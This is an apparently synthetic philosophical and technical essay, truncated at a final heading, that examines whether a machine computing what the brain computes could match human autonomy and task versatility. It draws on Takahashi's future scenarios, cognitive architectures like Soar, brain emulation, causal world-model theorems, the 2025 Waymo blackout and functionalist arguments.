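# Autonomy, task versatility and the argument that a machine computing what the brain computes would match it

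## The question and the argument from the brain

A machine is autonomous if it can pursue goals without human direction while its task and surroundings vary in unforeseen ways. Some writers hold that no machine designed by humans will ever be as autonomous as a person, because none can cope with as wide a range of situations. The usual reply, which many people find obvious, is that the brain is a physical object, so a machine that performed the same computation would have the same abilities. This reply rests on several separate claims, and its critics do not all reject the same one.

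Koichi Takahashi, who works on computational biology and AI alignment at the Japanese research institute RIKEN and at Keio University, summarized both sides in a few sentences of a short conference paper, *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, published in Japanese in 2018 and in English in 2023. Takahashi (2018) sorted the technology's long-term outcomes into four scenarios. In the upper-bound scenario, designed machines stay below the human level and never operate without instructions. If that view is right, the other three scenarios, in which machines become autonomous, never arise. In the ecosystem scenario, the machines form a web of interdependent agents that nobody can switch off. In the multipolar scenario, one of several agents might come to dominate if treaties or rivals did not hold it back. In the singleton scenario, a single agent has a decisive advantage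 over everybody else.

Takahashi describes the ceiling sometimes as sub-human capability and sometimes as a lack of autonomy. These do not quite coincide, since he allows for an ecosystem of agents that are autonomous and still below the human level. What joins them is task versatility, the ability to cope with a wide range of situations, including exceptional ones and changes in the environment, which he calls closely related to autonomy. Many arguments for the ceiling, he reports, amount to the claim that insurmountable obstacles keep any engineered design from human-like versatility. He does not say whose arguments he has in mind. (Adriana Braga and Robert Logan's 2017 paper "The Emperor of Strong AI Has No Clothes: Limits to Artificial Intelligence", which the collection *AI and the Singularity* reprints, is one candidate.)

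Takahashi answers that physics does not forbid such versatility, provided one takes the materialist standpoint that systems "computationally identical" to the neural connections in the human brain would have identical cognitive capabilities. His answer depends entirely on this standpoint, which he does not argue for. He also starts from the assumption that people will realise any technology the laws of physics permit, given sufficient resources. This assumption brings his answer close to a prediction that people will build such machines if they have the resources, which is a much stronger claim than that physics does not forbid them.

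He leaves three matters open. Nobody has verified what further technology is needed to design a good enough internal structure or what the development would cost, and researchers have not settled how much of human versatility comes from the interplay of brain, body and environment, or how much comes from functions a person learns. He also mentions that people might fail to design a machine with human-like versatility and yet design one that improves its own structure until it has that versatility. A consistent upper-bound view has to rule that out too, and Takahashi's definition of the scenario does cover the "descendants" of designed machines.

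### Architecture, automation and versatility

The upper-bound view is a claim about cognitive architectures. Langley, Laird and Rogers (2009), in *Cognitive architectures*, define a cognitive architecture as the aspects of an agent that stay constant over time and across domains. These are its short-term and long-term memories, the format of their contents, and the processes that use and alter those contents. The definition excludes the agent's knowledge and beliefs. *Cognitive architectures* compares this to a building, whose architecture includes the foundation, roof and rooms but not the furniture.

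Soar is a standard example. John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began it at Carnegie Mellon University in the early 1980s. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) gives its aim as general AI agents, whereas the developers of the related architecture ACT-R chiefly wanted to model human behaviour. A Soar agent stores its know-how as if-then rules. In each cycle, the rules propose possible next steps, Soar selects one, and further rules apply it to the current state of the problem. If the rules are not enough to choose a step or carry it out, the agent reaches an impasse, and Soar sets a new goal of finding out what to do. The agent works on that goal through the same cycle, drawing on its memory of facts or past episodes if needed. When it finds a result, a learning mechanism called chunking stores the result and the conditions that mattered as a new rule, so that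 in similar situations the agent can act without reaching the impasse again.

With different rules, the same machinery has modelled fighter pilots in military training exercises and controlled characters in computer games. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) likens Soar's writing of new rules to a program updating its own source code. The new rules still count as knowledge, though, because the cycle, the response to impasses and the chunking mechanism stay as their designers left them. The term "cognitive architecture" also applies to systems that aren't rule-based. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) traces the development from Soar and ACT-R to today's agents built around language models.

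Soar's impasses are a small provision that its designers made for unexpected situations. On the upper-bound view, no set of such provisions that people could devise would match human versatility. The evidence in 2009 was at least consistent with this view. Langley and colleagues wrote that most architectures could learn in some form, but that none had improved with experience as richly as humans do. However, their finding covered only the systems of the time, so it does not establish a limit on all future systems.

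Automation requires much less than autonomy. An automated machine carries out a task under conditions that its designers foresaw. A dishwasher runs its programme without supervision, but it would run the same programme if someone had loaded it with books. Takahashi at one point measures autonomy as the amount of time a machine can act without human directions, and on that measure alone a street lamp with a light sensor would score highly. The time indicates autonomy only if something unplanned happens during it. Langley and colleagues propose better tests. One is to place an agent in an open-ended environment, such as a simulated planetary expedition, and measure how long it continues before it fails or stops acting. Another is to let it ask for instructions when it does not know how to proceed, and count how often it asks.

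Confusingly, they use "versatility" to mean how little effort it takes developers to get an architecture working across a given set of tasks. An architecture could do well by that standard even if each system built on it did only one job. Takahashi's task versatility is instead the range of situations that a running system can cope with without further work by its developers.

### What "the same computation" can mean

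A machine can match the brain's computation in amount, in input-output behaviour or in internal causal organisation, and people slide between these easily.

The simplest way to compare a machine's computation with the brain's is by amount. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, measures it in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations (arithmetic steps such as additions) per second. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, he judges it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain. But a computer that fast could use all of its computation for weather forecasts, so matching the brain's amount of computation makes its abilities possible without providing any of them.

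For the difference between behaviour and organisation there is a formal definition, which Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom gave in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap they wrote at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Take a system with an internal state x, which changes under inputs I and produces outputs O:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system has its own state X and functions F and G. It *simulates* the original if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it produces the same outputs within a tolerance. It *emulates* the original if, in addition, F = f up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. The outputs then agree because the inner dynamics agree, not because someone tuned G to match them.

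This requirement is too strict for brains. Even three neurons can form a chaotic system, in which tiny initial differences grow until two runs become unrelated, so no copy would track a particular brain for long. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest requiring only that the model's error stay below the brain's own noise. The copy's activity would then be practically indistinguishable from activity the original might have produced.

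Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues adopt the same distinction in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) and illustrate it with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model can reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly. If someone asks it about a childhood memory that the diary does not mention, it will most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the actual memory trace or report that there is none. The diary contains too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

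The diary model matches its original only on a sample of behaviour. A machine that matched the brain on every possible input, including unfamiliar ones, would have the brain's capabilities by definition, because capability is a matter of what a system does in the situations it meets. Nobody can test every input, but equal causal organisation gives a reason to expect the match to hold in untested situations, which are the ones that matter for versatility.

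Takahashi's "computationally identical" is best read in this last sense, as equal organisation, but this leaves the level of detail unspecified. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels, from abstract computational modules down to quantum interactions between molecules. In an informal poll at their 2007 workshop, most participants guessed that emulation would need something between networks of spiking neurons and a model that also tracks the concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters. Eighteen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still describe the question of which biological details are necessary as central and unresolved. Takahashi mentions only neural connections, which is probably too little if taken literally, because a map of which neuron connects to which leaves much about the behaviour of the cells and synapses undetermined.

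### The argument in four premises

Written out, the argument from the brain goes like this:

1. The brain's abilities arise from physical processes.
2. What matters in those processes is computation, at some level of detail.
3. A machine can carry out that computation.
4. Ability follows from the computation alone.

Hence a machine could have the brain's abilities, task versatility among them.

Functionalists, who hold that mental abilities depend on how a system's parts work together and not on what those parts are made of, can accept all four. Those who disagree fall into the following groups.

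- Dualists, who take the mind to be something over and above the physical, deny premise 1.
- Those who hold that thinking is not computation deny premise 2, or premise 3 if they believe that the brain's physics does something no computer can calculate.
- Those who point to cost limit premise 3: a machine could carry out the computation, but nobody could afford to copy it or to find it again by learning.
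- Those who hold that intelligence needs a body and a world limit premise 4, because on their view part of the ability lies outside the brain.
- Those who hold that human capability is mostly learned also limit premise 4: the brain's basic design yields little until years of experience have filled it.

Sandberg and Bostrom's list of the assumptions behind brain emulation clarifies several of the premises. They call physicalism, which is roughly premise 1, convenient but not necessary, since some non-physicalist theories would also let mental properties appear in an emulation. Premise 2 depends on what they call scale separation, the existence of a level at which the larger and slower dynamics are not sensitive to the details of the smaller and faster ones. A laser has such a level, so one can predict how its light modes grow and decay without following the atoms, whereas a turbulent fluid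 has none and one must simulate its entire microscale. Whether the brain has a suitable level is an empirical question. Some of the evidence is unfavourable to emulation, since stimulating individual neurons can influence a sensory decision, which means that very small disturbances sometimes grow into differences in behaviour. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if the brain had no such level.

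Premise 3 requires that a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can compute the brain's activity, or at least that any uncomputable part makes no difference to behaviour. Premise 4, as stated, is stronger than what proponents of brain emulation assume, which is that accurate behaviour requires simulating the brain and some parts of the body, but not the entire body. A perfect copy of a brain's computation would not cope with anything if it had no senses or limbs, real or simulated.

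There is also a gap between the conclusion, which concerns a machine that runs the brain's computation, and the upper-bound view it is supposed to refute, which concerns machines that people design. Sandberg and Bostrom stress that emulating a brain requires little understanding of the whole. A database of the low-level parts and the local rules by which they change state might be enough, and the experimenters might never find out how the parts produce intelligence. Someone could therefore accept all four premises and still maintain that people will never work out for themselves a design as versatile as the one evolution produced, though not that the ceiling applies to all machines.

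### Possible, affordable, known how to build

"Can" in premise 3 could mean three things. A machine with human versatility is possible in principle if nothing in physics or mathematics rules it out. It is affordable if somebody could pay for the hardware, energy and development. People know how to build it if they have a design or copying procedure they could follow.

Possibility in principle guarantees neither of the others. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that even if a Turing machine can compute everything that physical systems compute, the computation may not be feasible. Carlsmith grants that sufficiently powerful computers could in principle match the brain, and asks only how powerful they would have to be, but computing power is only one of the things needed.

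Scientists understand the basic mechanics well at the level of molecules, but the computing power a model needs rises rapidly with finer detail, and at the quantum level it may be out of reach. A model built from abstract modules could need little computing power, but nobody knows what the modules should do.

Takahashi shows at most that a machine could match the brain in principle, and only for people who share his materialist standpoint. He says it is still unclear whether anyone can develop the technology at a realistic cost. He adds that physical law does not prohibit an everyday device with the brain's amount of computation, but this does not address how to design one. Still, he defines the upper-bound view as the claim that machines are *inherently* limited, and showing possibility in principle is the right way to answer that claim. It is a weaker objection to say only that the machine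 would cost too much or that nobody knows how to build it, because cheaper hardware or a good idea could overturn it.

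## Why autonomy depends on versatility

Takahashi treats a limit on versatility as a limit on autonomy. This step needs an argument, since many narrow machines run unsupervised for years.

Thórisson and Helgasson (2012) reviewed nine cognitive architectures in *Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy*, asking how well each would serve an imaginary exploration robot. The robot might land on Mars, in the Sahara, in the Amazon jungle or deep in the ocean, and neither it nor its makers know which beforehand. It has a body that can withstand the local conditions, some general knowledge and the goal of exploring.

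The robot's sensors deliver far more data than it can process, so it has to choose what to attend to. To choose well, it must predict which events are more likely. It has to reason about consequences before it acts rather than rely on trial and error, because one irreversible mistake could end the mission. It also has to build models of its surroundings to infer the many causes it can't see. If the robot had a single known destination, engineers could work out much of this in advance and store the answers, but here they can't.

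Thórisson and Helgasson include such unforeseen variation in their definition of autonomy, and also require the system to learn to do better. This definition already ties autonomy to versatility, so for anyone who accepts it, the example illustrates the link more than it proves it.

The standard is also higher than any person meets. In *Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy: Commentary and Response*, a set of replies edited by Duch, Tan and Franklin (2012), the cognitive scientist Frank van der Velde pointed out that astronauts train for a long time before going into space, and that a city dweller would hardly survive alone in the Amazon. A person also needs some twenty years of development first. Thórisson and Helgasson answered that the example was hypothetical and that the robot's sturdy body would let it learn on the job more safely than a human could. Their answer is fair for a thought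 experiment, but it means a machine could fail their test and still be as versatile as a person.

### Four tests, and the verdicts of 2012

Thórisson and Helgasson derived four tests from the robot's needs. Their verdicts on Soar and ACT-R, the two best-known architectures in the review, were as follows.

| Test | What the system must do | Soar | ACT-R 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time operation | Keep pace with outside events and let the passage of time affect its decisions | Not addressed | Not addressed |
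| Resource management | Divide limited processing, memory and time according to importance | No | Not supported |
| Learning | Improve with experience | Yes | Yes |
| Meta-learning | Improve its own way of learning | No | Not supported |

Soar failed on resources because its design assumes it can always process all its input. It failed on real time because an impasse can make one decision cycle much longer than the next, and nothing in the cycle adjusts to a deadline. A Soar-controlled robot that did not know what to do on a riverbank would in effect pause to work it out, even if the water was rising. ACT-R filters what it perceives, but without accounting for how much processing capacity is left. On meta-learning, Soar could reason about its own operation but could not change its core learning mechanisms, and ACT-R could not inspect itself.

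Thórisson and Helgasson went further and called Soar incapable of real-time operation in principle. This is defensible only if it means that Soar's design doesn't guarantee that it will keep up with events, since Soar agents had already taken part in simulated air combat for military training. Soar scored 7 out of 20 and ACT-R 6, while Ikon Flux scored highest with 17. These scores should be treated with some caution, because Ikon Flux was a main influence on the architecture that the reviewers' own project was developing, and the reviewers acknowledged that nobody had yet evaluated Ikon Flux rigorously.

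These verdicts describe Soar and ACT-R as they were in 2012, and for ACT-R only one numbered version, so they are not evidence about either architecture today. The verdict on meta-learning still fits Soar as Laird described it in 2022.

Of the four requirements, meta-learning is the most doubtful. Pei Wang, who designed one of the other architectures in the review, objected that the term means different things in different systems. Changing an inference rule counts as meta-learning in a system that builds the rule into its fixed machinery, but as ordinary learning in one that stores the rule as knowledge. Wang added that every system needs an unchanging core. Thórisson and Helgasson conceded, in reply to other commentators, that the brain's fixed structures and operating principles prevent people from deliberately rebuilding their own architecture. So human versatility does not require that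 kind of meta-learning.

Thórisson and Helgasson insisted on it because they thought a system with human-level abilities would be too large and complex for people to write by hand, so its designers would have to leave much of its growth to the system itself. For hand-built designs, this is close to the upper-bound view. But they drew the opposite conclusion about machines in general, because they expected that a modest design would get past the limit by reorganising itself.

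### How many responses a machine needs

The British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby had given a more exact reason in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). His law of requisite variety concerns a regulator meant to keep some outcome steady despite disturbances.

Suppose a regulator has two responses to eight possible disturbances, and under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Each response can then produce a given outcome for at most one disturbance, so at most two disturbances can lead to the same outcome. The eight disturbances therefore lead to at least four outcomes, however well the regulator chooses. It would need eight responses to hold the outcome to a single value.

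The second supposition matters a great deal. A thick wall keeps a room dry in drizzle, rain and hail without responding to any of them. If one response gives the same outcome for up to four disturbances, two responses can be enough for all eight. Much ordinary engineering uses sealed housings, heavy foundations and wide tolerances in this way, to make differences in the surroundings irrelevant.

Under Ashby's law, it also doesn't matter how a machine produces its responses. Eight stored reactions satisfy the law, and so does a single method that works out the right reaction each time. If the designers know the eight disturbances, they can store the reactions, and the result is automation. Otherwise the machine needs the method, which requires information about how the disturbances act. Ashby and Roger Conant took up this point in a 1970 paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must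 be a model of that system", but their theorem was weaker than the title. Richens and Everitt (2024) note in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that it establishes only that there is a best regulator whose action is a fixed function of the system's state, and that this function could be trivial, such as always giving the same action.

### What an adaptable agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt, of Google DeepMind, proved a stronger result about distribution shift, which is a difference between the conditions a system meets and those it was trained or designed for. They asked what an agent must know to make good decisions under many such shifts without retraining.

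Correlations are not enough to guide decisions when conditions change. Someone checks an outdoor thermometer each morning to decide whether to take a coat, and past records show that the reading and the air temperature go together. If the weather turns cold early, the person should trust the reading, but if a neighbour's heating vent starts blowing on the thermometer, they should ignore it. The records are consistent both with the air warming the thermometer and with the thermometer warming the air. Only the first explanation leads to the right decision after both changes, so someone who decides well in both cases has the direction of causation right.

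The theorem generalises this. Its causal model is a network showing which variables influence which others, and with what probabilities. A shift is either a local intervention, which fixes or alters a variable by a rule that does not depend on the others, or a random mixture of such interventions. An agent's regret is how far its expected utility falls short of that of the best possible policy. If an agent has zero regret under all these shifts, its decisions determine the full causal network of everything that affects the utility. If its regret is small, they determine an approximate network, with an error that grows in proportion to the regret.

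The proof shows how to recover the network from the agent's choices. Two shifts that call for different decisions can be mixed so that the first occurs with probability p and the second otherwise. As p rises from 0 to 1, the best decision changes at some point, where the two decisions must have equal expected utility. This gives an equation for the unknown probabilities, and enough mixtures give enough equations to solve for the whole network. The agent's policy therefore contains the same information as a diagram of the network, even if the agent stores nothing that looks like one.

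The assumptions are considerable:

- The agent makes one decision, which affects its utility but not the environment. Diagnosis and classification fit this, but steering a vehicle doesn't.
- The best decision depends on the state of the environment, since otherwise there would be nothing to adapt to.
- The agent does well under local interventions on every variable in the environment.
- The agent knows which shift has occurred. This makes its task easier, so whatever it must know here it must also know when it has to find out for itself.
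- The result holds for almost all environments, with exceptions for some in which the numbers happen to cancel exactly.

Richens and Everitt think they can remove the first assumption, which they say mainly simplifies the proofs. The theorem's restriction to changes in known variables matters more for the exploration robot. Richens and Everitt say that interventions do not naturally represent a shift that introduces new variables. A robot in the Amazon would meet things for which it had no variable.

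A second result concerns new goals instead of new conditions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, define a world model as an approximation of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state. (The term is used loosely elsewhere, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people also apply it to video generators and learned simulators.) Their agent receives goals made up of sequences of up to n sub-goals, and either-or combinations of these. On every such goal its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Anyone who can query its policy can then estimate each transition probability P with an error of at most

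√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

When a transition happens half the time, a perfect agent that handles sequences of 51 sub-goals is enough to determine the transition's probability to within 0.1. An agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate gives the same accuracy if it handles sequences of 501. So even an agent that often fails must have learned a good deal about its environment if it handles long enough sequences of sub-goals.

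The method amounts to offering the agent bets. For example, a robot faces a door that sometimes sticks. It can meet its goal either by pressing button A and then having the door open on at most 70 of the next 100 pushes, or by pressing button B and then having it open on more than 70. A competent robot presses the button for the likelier result. When the offer is repeated with other thresholds, the threshold at which the robot switches buttons is roughly the number of times the door opens per 100 pushes.

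This theorem assumes that there are finitely many states, that the agent can reach any state from any other, that it has at least two possible actions, and that transition probabilities never change. It also assumes that the agent sees the complete state and never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state or act randomly. For agents that act randomly, the estimate is less accurate and δ must be below one half.

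Richens and colleagues also tested the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their trained agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's condition, but the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. An environment with 20 states is tiny, so the test checks the method and isn't evidence about agents in real use.

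Neither theorem fully covers the exploration robot, which acts on a world that also changes. The 2024 theorem assumes that the world can change but the agent does not affect it, while the 2025 theorem assumes that the agent acts in a world whose rules stay fixed. Together they show that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. An agent could therefore be impressive at any task in familiar surroundings and still lack the knowledge it would need elsewhere. Both theorems prove that the model can be recovered from the agent's behaviour, but they do not establish whether the agent uses it to plan.

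Richens and colleagues take their theorem to imply a limit on AI, because an agent can generalise no better than it can learn how the world works, and real environments are open, complicated and hard to learn. But they apply this limit to any agent, natural or artificial. The theorem supports the upper-bound view only if people can learn models of the world that no designed machine could, and it gives no reason to believe that.

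### Learning from little experience

The theorems specify what an adaptable agent must have learned, but not how quickly it must learn it. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defined a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills over a range of tasks, taking into account its prior knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks differ from those it has encountered before.

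By this definition, skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can increase skill with training data or built-in knowledge. If two programs start with the same prior knowledge and become equally good at a board game, one after ten million practice games and the other after fifty, the second is more intelligent. Chollet's ARC puzzles, which are often used to compare current systems, grew out of this idea.

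Learning efficiently matters to autonomy because an unfamiliar situation offers few chances to practise. Wang similarly defines intelligence as adapting to the environment with insufficient knowledge and resources, a definition Thórisson and Helgasson broadly accept. A system could in theory become versatile without learning efficiently if its developers gave it enough experience in advance to cover almost everything. How well that works depends on how many situations the experience leaves out and how often the system meets them.

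### Why rare situations dominate

A machine that works alone has to handle many situations in a row. If it handles each one successfully with probability p, and the situations are independent, its chance of handling n of them without a failure is pⁿ. At 99.9% success per situation, its chance of handling 1,000 situations without a failure is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 99.99%, the chance is about 90%. To have a 99% chance, the machine would need a success rate of about 99.999% per situation.

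The remaining failures are mostly in unusual situations. Suppose that 99% of the situations a machine meets are routine and it handles all of them, but it handles only 90% of the unusual ones. Its overall success rate is 99.9%, and more practice on routine situations would not raise that rate. To reach 99.99%, it would have to handle 99% of the unusual situations, which may have little in common with one another. Developers would also find it hard to measure progress, because a trial of 1,000 situations would include only about ten unusual ones.

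This calculation assumes that one failure ends the run. Real machines can often recover or ask a person for help, in which case a 99.9% success rate may be workable. The calculation also assumes that failures are independent. If a single cause makes many situations unusual at once, there may not be enough people to help.

This happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across a third of the city, according to Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025). Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company, had cars on the streets with nobody at the wheel. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) described videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

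According to Waymo's account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but may occasionally ask for confirmation before crossing. The trade site IoT Insider reported that these requests go to human support teams and that Waymo introduced them out of caution during its early deployment. Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but that the requests spiked. This created a backlog, and in some cases the delayed replies added to congestion on streets that were already overwhelmed.

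Waymo did not publish how often its cars request help. If they requested it at one dark signal in twenty, ten crossings a day across the fleet would produce a request about every other day, while 7,000 would produce about 350 a day, many of them at about the same time. A support team that could easily handle the first load might be far too small for the second. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society also observed that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that remote assistants might have to move particular cars first to clear the rest. That is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

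The engineers had foreseen the dark traffic light, but the system could not handle thousands of them at once while the cars relied on a shared source of help. During the blackout the company told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves, as Smart Cities Dive reported, and afterwards it began a software update to give them more context about regional power cuts. The adaptation came from the company's staff, so it does not count towards the cars' own task versatility.

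The case is limited evidence of a gap between machines and people. Waymo gave the figure of 7,000 without saying how many crossings went badly or needed a human reply. Human drivers also had trouble, since police officers had to direct traffic by hand and the city advised residents to stay at home. Waymo said in a statement quoted by eWeek that the scale of the outage and the number of dead signals were the main causes of the gridlock. That may be true, but the company had an interest in saying so.

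### Autonomy without versatility

A thermostat can run unattended for decades, but Thórisson and Helgasson give it as their example of zero autonomy. Two responses are enough because it faces only one kind of disturbance and a half-degree error doesn't matter. It also doesn't need a model of the house. This agrees with another theorem by Richens and colleagues, which shows that even an optimal policy need not contain any information about the environment's transition probabilities if its goals are decided by the very next step.

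Similarly, an industrial robot in a fenced cell can weld car bodies all night because engineers have fixed the position of each part, kept people out and arranged for the line to stop if something is wrong. In Ashby's terms, they reduced the number of disturbances instead of giving the robot more responses. The versatility lies with the engineers and the maintenance crew, who step in when a part arrives bent.

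These examples refute the claim that a machine needs versatility to run unattended, but not the narrower claim that it needs versatility to pursue goals while conditions vary in ways nobody has foreseen or removed.

Another objection is that versatility is only part of autonomy. Cristiano Castelfranchi, an Italian cognitive scientist, argued in the commentaries that Duch and colleagues edited that autonomy is a relation, since an agent is autonomous from something and in some respect. It may be independent of its physical surroundings, so that stimuli do not simply drive its behaviour, or of other agents who could influence or control it. It may have its own goals or only carry out orders, and it may have its own sources of information or depend on what others tell it. Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, had already distinguished executive autonomy,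 which concerns how an agent carries out a task, from motivational autonomy, which concerns whose goals it pursues.

The Waymo cars show why these distinctions are useful. A car steers independently of its passenger, takes its destination from the passenger, and sometimes depends on a remote employee for the belief that it is safe to cross. Simply calling the car autonomous or not would hide these differences. Thórisson and Helgasson replied that such fine distinctions were excessive for the primitive architectures of 2012. That was reasonable for their purpose, but it does not refute Castelfranchi's point. Versatility is not sufficient for autonomy in his fuller sense, because a machine that could do any task a person can, but did nothing until somebody told it to, would have no goals of its own.

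Another commentator, the roboticist Nikolaos Mavridis, questioned whether an autonomous system should have to work in isolation. People owe much of their ability to teachers, colleagues and books, and he saw no reason to require a machine to be more self-sufficient. On this view, a car acts sensibly when it asks for help, and knowing when to ask is part of coping with unusual situations. The San Francisco case shows that help must also be available when many machines ask at once.

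Autonomy still depends on versatility despite these objections, but the dependence is conditional and a matter of degree. A machine needs enough versatility to handle the variation that its designers have not removed and that other people or machines will not handle for it. If machines' versatility always stayed below the human level, they would be unable to work unaided wherever the full human range is necessary. That limit would not prevent them from working without instructions in settings that are simpler or that people have simplified.

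## The view that the same computation gives the same capability

Functionalists think that a mind's abilities depend on how it is organised, not on what it is made of, so they see no reason in principle why a machine must remain less versatile than a person.

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam gave functionalism its classic form in the 1960s. He was arguing against the theory that each mental state is one particular physical state of the brain. If that were true of pain, a mammal, a reptile and an octopus could all feel pain only if their very different nervous systems shared some physical-chemical state, which Putnam thought very unlikely. He proposed that pain is whatever state tends to result from injury and tends to make the animal protect itself. Different physical states can play this role in different creatures, which philosophers call multiple realisability.

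Abilities fit this idea even better than pain does. An abacus, a mechanical till and a phone can all be used to add, and nobody thinks the phone only imitates addition. But the fact that several materials can fill a role doesn't mean that every material can. Octopuses and people, for example, both have living neurons that signal with electricity and chemicals. To extend the point to silicon, a functionalist has to specify what a computer would need to have in common with a brain.

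### Computation as causal organisation

The philosopher David Chalmers answered this in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2012), which he wrote in 1993. He treats a computation as an abstract description of causal organisation. A physical system implements a computation if one can group its physical states into types that correspond to the computation's formal states, and if each type reliably causes the type that the formal rules prescribe next.

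A turnstile can have two formal states, locked and unlocked. A coin unlocks it, and a visitor's push then turns it and locks it again. Springs and latches can implement these rules, and so can a microchip with an electric bolt.

Some critics thought that a definition like this would apply to everything. John Searle claimed that, suitably interpreted, his wall was running the word processor WordStar. Putnam, who had turned against functionalism by 1988, argued that almost any object implements every simple automaton. An object's exact physical state never repeats, so one can label a rock's successive states over ten minutes to match any sequence of turnstile states. Chalmers replies that such labels fit only what actually happened. Nothing about the rock determines what would have come next if a visitor had pushed instead of paying. His definition requires the right transition for every entry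 in the rule table, including unused ones. This requirement also makes the definition useful for thinking about versatility, which depends on what a system would do in new situations.

Chalmers describes the overall state of a system like a brain as a list of the states of its many separate parts, with a rule for how each part's next state depends on the others. A system of 1,000 parts with ten possible states each has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ overall states, and an implementation must make the correct transition from every one. There is no reason to think a wall would meet these conditions by accident. Because the description includes the parts, two systems can have the same input-output behaviour without having the same organisation.

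Chalmers then argues that beliefs, learning and perception depend only on organisation, because people define them by their causal roles. He excepts whatever the environment contributes. For example, nobody can know that it is raining unless it is. Flying and digestion depend on more than organisation. An aeroplane can keep its internal pattern of interactions while parked on the ground, and a metal stomach that copied the causal pattern of a real one would not break down food.

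The cognitive scientist Harnad (2012) disagrees, arguing in *The causal topography of cognition* that computers can simulate the causal structure of cognition but not implement it. The usual comparison is with a simulated storm, which produces no water. This comparison has some force against the claim that a simulation really thinks or feels, but much less against a claim about capability. The brain contributes to what a person can do by sending signals along nerves, and a simulation connected to motors could send signals too.

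### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers uses a thought experiment to argue about conscious experience. A simpler version, about behaviour, makes the functionalist claim more concrete.

Suppose a surgeon replaces one of a person's neurons with a chip that responds to any incoming signals exactly as the neuron would have. The neighbouring neurons receive the same signals they would have received anyway, so they, the rest of the brain and the muscles all work as before. The same reasoning applies to each later replacement, so after about a hundred billion, no neurons are left and the person still deals with every situation as before. Chalmers assumes in his own version that behaviour stays the same. To reach his conclusion about experience, he adds that a person whose behaviour and functional states stayed fixed could not notice any change in their experience.

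The behavioural version rests on several assumptions:

- The chip reproduces every way in which the neuron influences other cells. These might include slow chemical signals, local electric fields and the growth of new connections. Leaving one out might make no visible difference after the first replacement and a large one after the billionth.
- The chip changes with experience as the neuron would. Otherwise the person would keep old skills but stop learning, and would be much less versatile as a result.
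- Small errors in the chips do not add up.
- Such a chip is possible. Someone who believes that neurons do something no chip can do will object to the first replacement.

The thought experiment therefore can't prove that a machine could match the brain, but it reduces the question to one about single cells. If the first three assumptions hold, nobody can consistently accept that every neuron is replaceable but deny that the whole brain is. A critic then has to identify some influence of a neuron that no device could reproduce.

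### What materialism leaves out

Takahashi's materialist standpoint goes further than materialism, which supports only the claim that an atom-for-atom duplicate of a person would have the same abilities. A rack of processors is not such a duplicate. Searle thinks that brains produce minds by their biology, much as stomachs digest, and the physicist Roger Penrose thinks that the brain relies on physical processes no computer can calculate. Neither view requires anything non-physical. Takahashi's view that an identical computation is enough therefore needs two claims beyond materialism.

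The first is the physical Church-Turing thesis, that a Turing machine can simulate any physical process to any desired accuracy. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing put forward a different thesis in the 1930s, about what a person can calculate by following fixed rules with pencil and paper. Their thesis is very widely accepted, but it implies nothing about the brain unless the brain works by following such rules. The physical thesis is a claim about nature, so a discovery in physics could overturn it.

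Chalmers thinks the evidence firmly supports this view. As far as anyone knows, the low-level laws of physics are computable. The brain is a network of parts that obey those laws, so a computer could simulate the network. The argument would hold even if the physics inside black holes were not computable, as long as the physics that matters in a warm, wet brain is.

The second claim is that some level of detail is enough. If the physical thesis holds down to the level of particles, this is trivially true, because one could in principle simulate every particle. Nobody could run that simulation, so a practical one would need a coarser level, such as neurons and synapses. The computability of physics doesn't guarantee that a coarser level is enough. That depends on the scale separation that Sandberg and Bostrom described.

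Chalmers thinks the right level is probably that of neurons or something higher, but he allows that it may turn out to be very fine. He also doesn't claim that the brain is a Turing machine, that it follows rules or that it manipulates symbols. Calling his position minimal computationalism, he lists three discoveries that would refute it:

- the laws of physics are uncomputable in a way that affects thinking
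- thinking depends on infinite precision in some continuous quantity
- a non-physical substance with uncomputable workings takes part in thinking

He considers all three unlikely. The position is easy to defend because it rests on so few claims about what kind of computation the brain performs, but for the same reason it is of little use to an engineer.

### Noise and chaos

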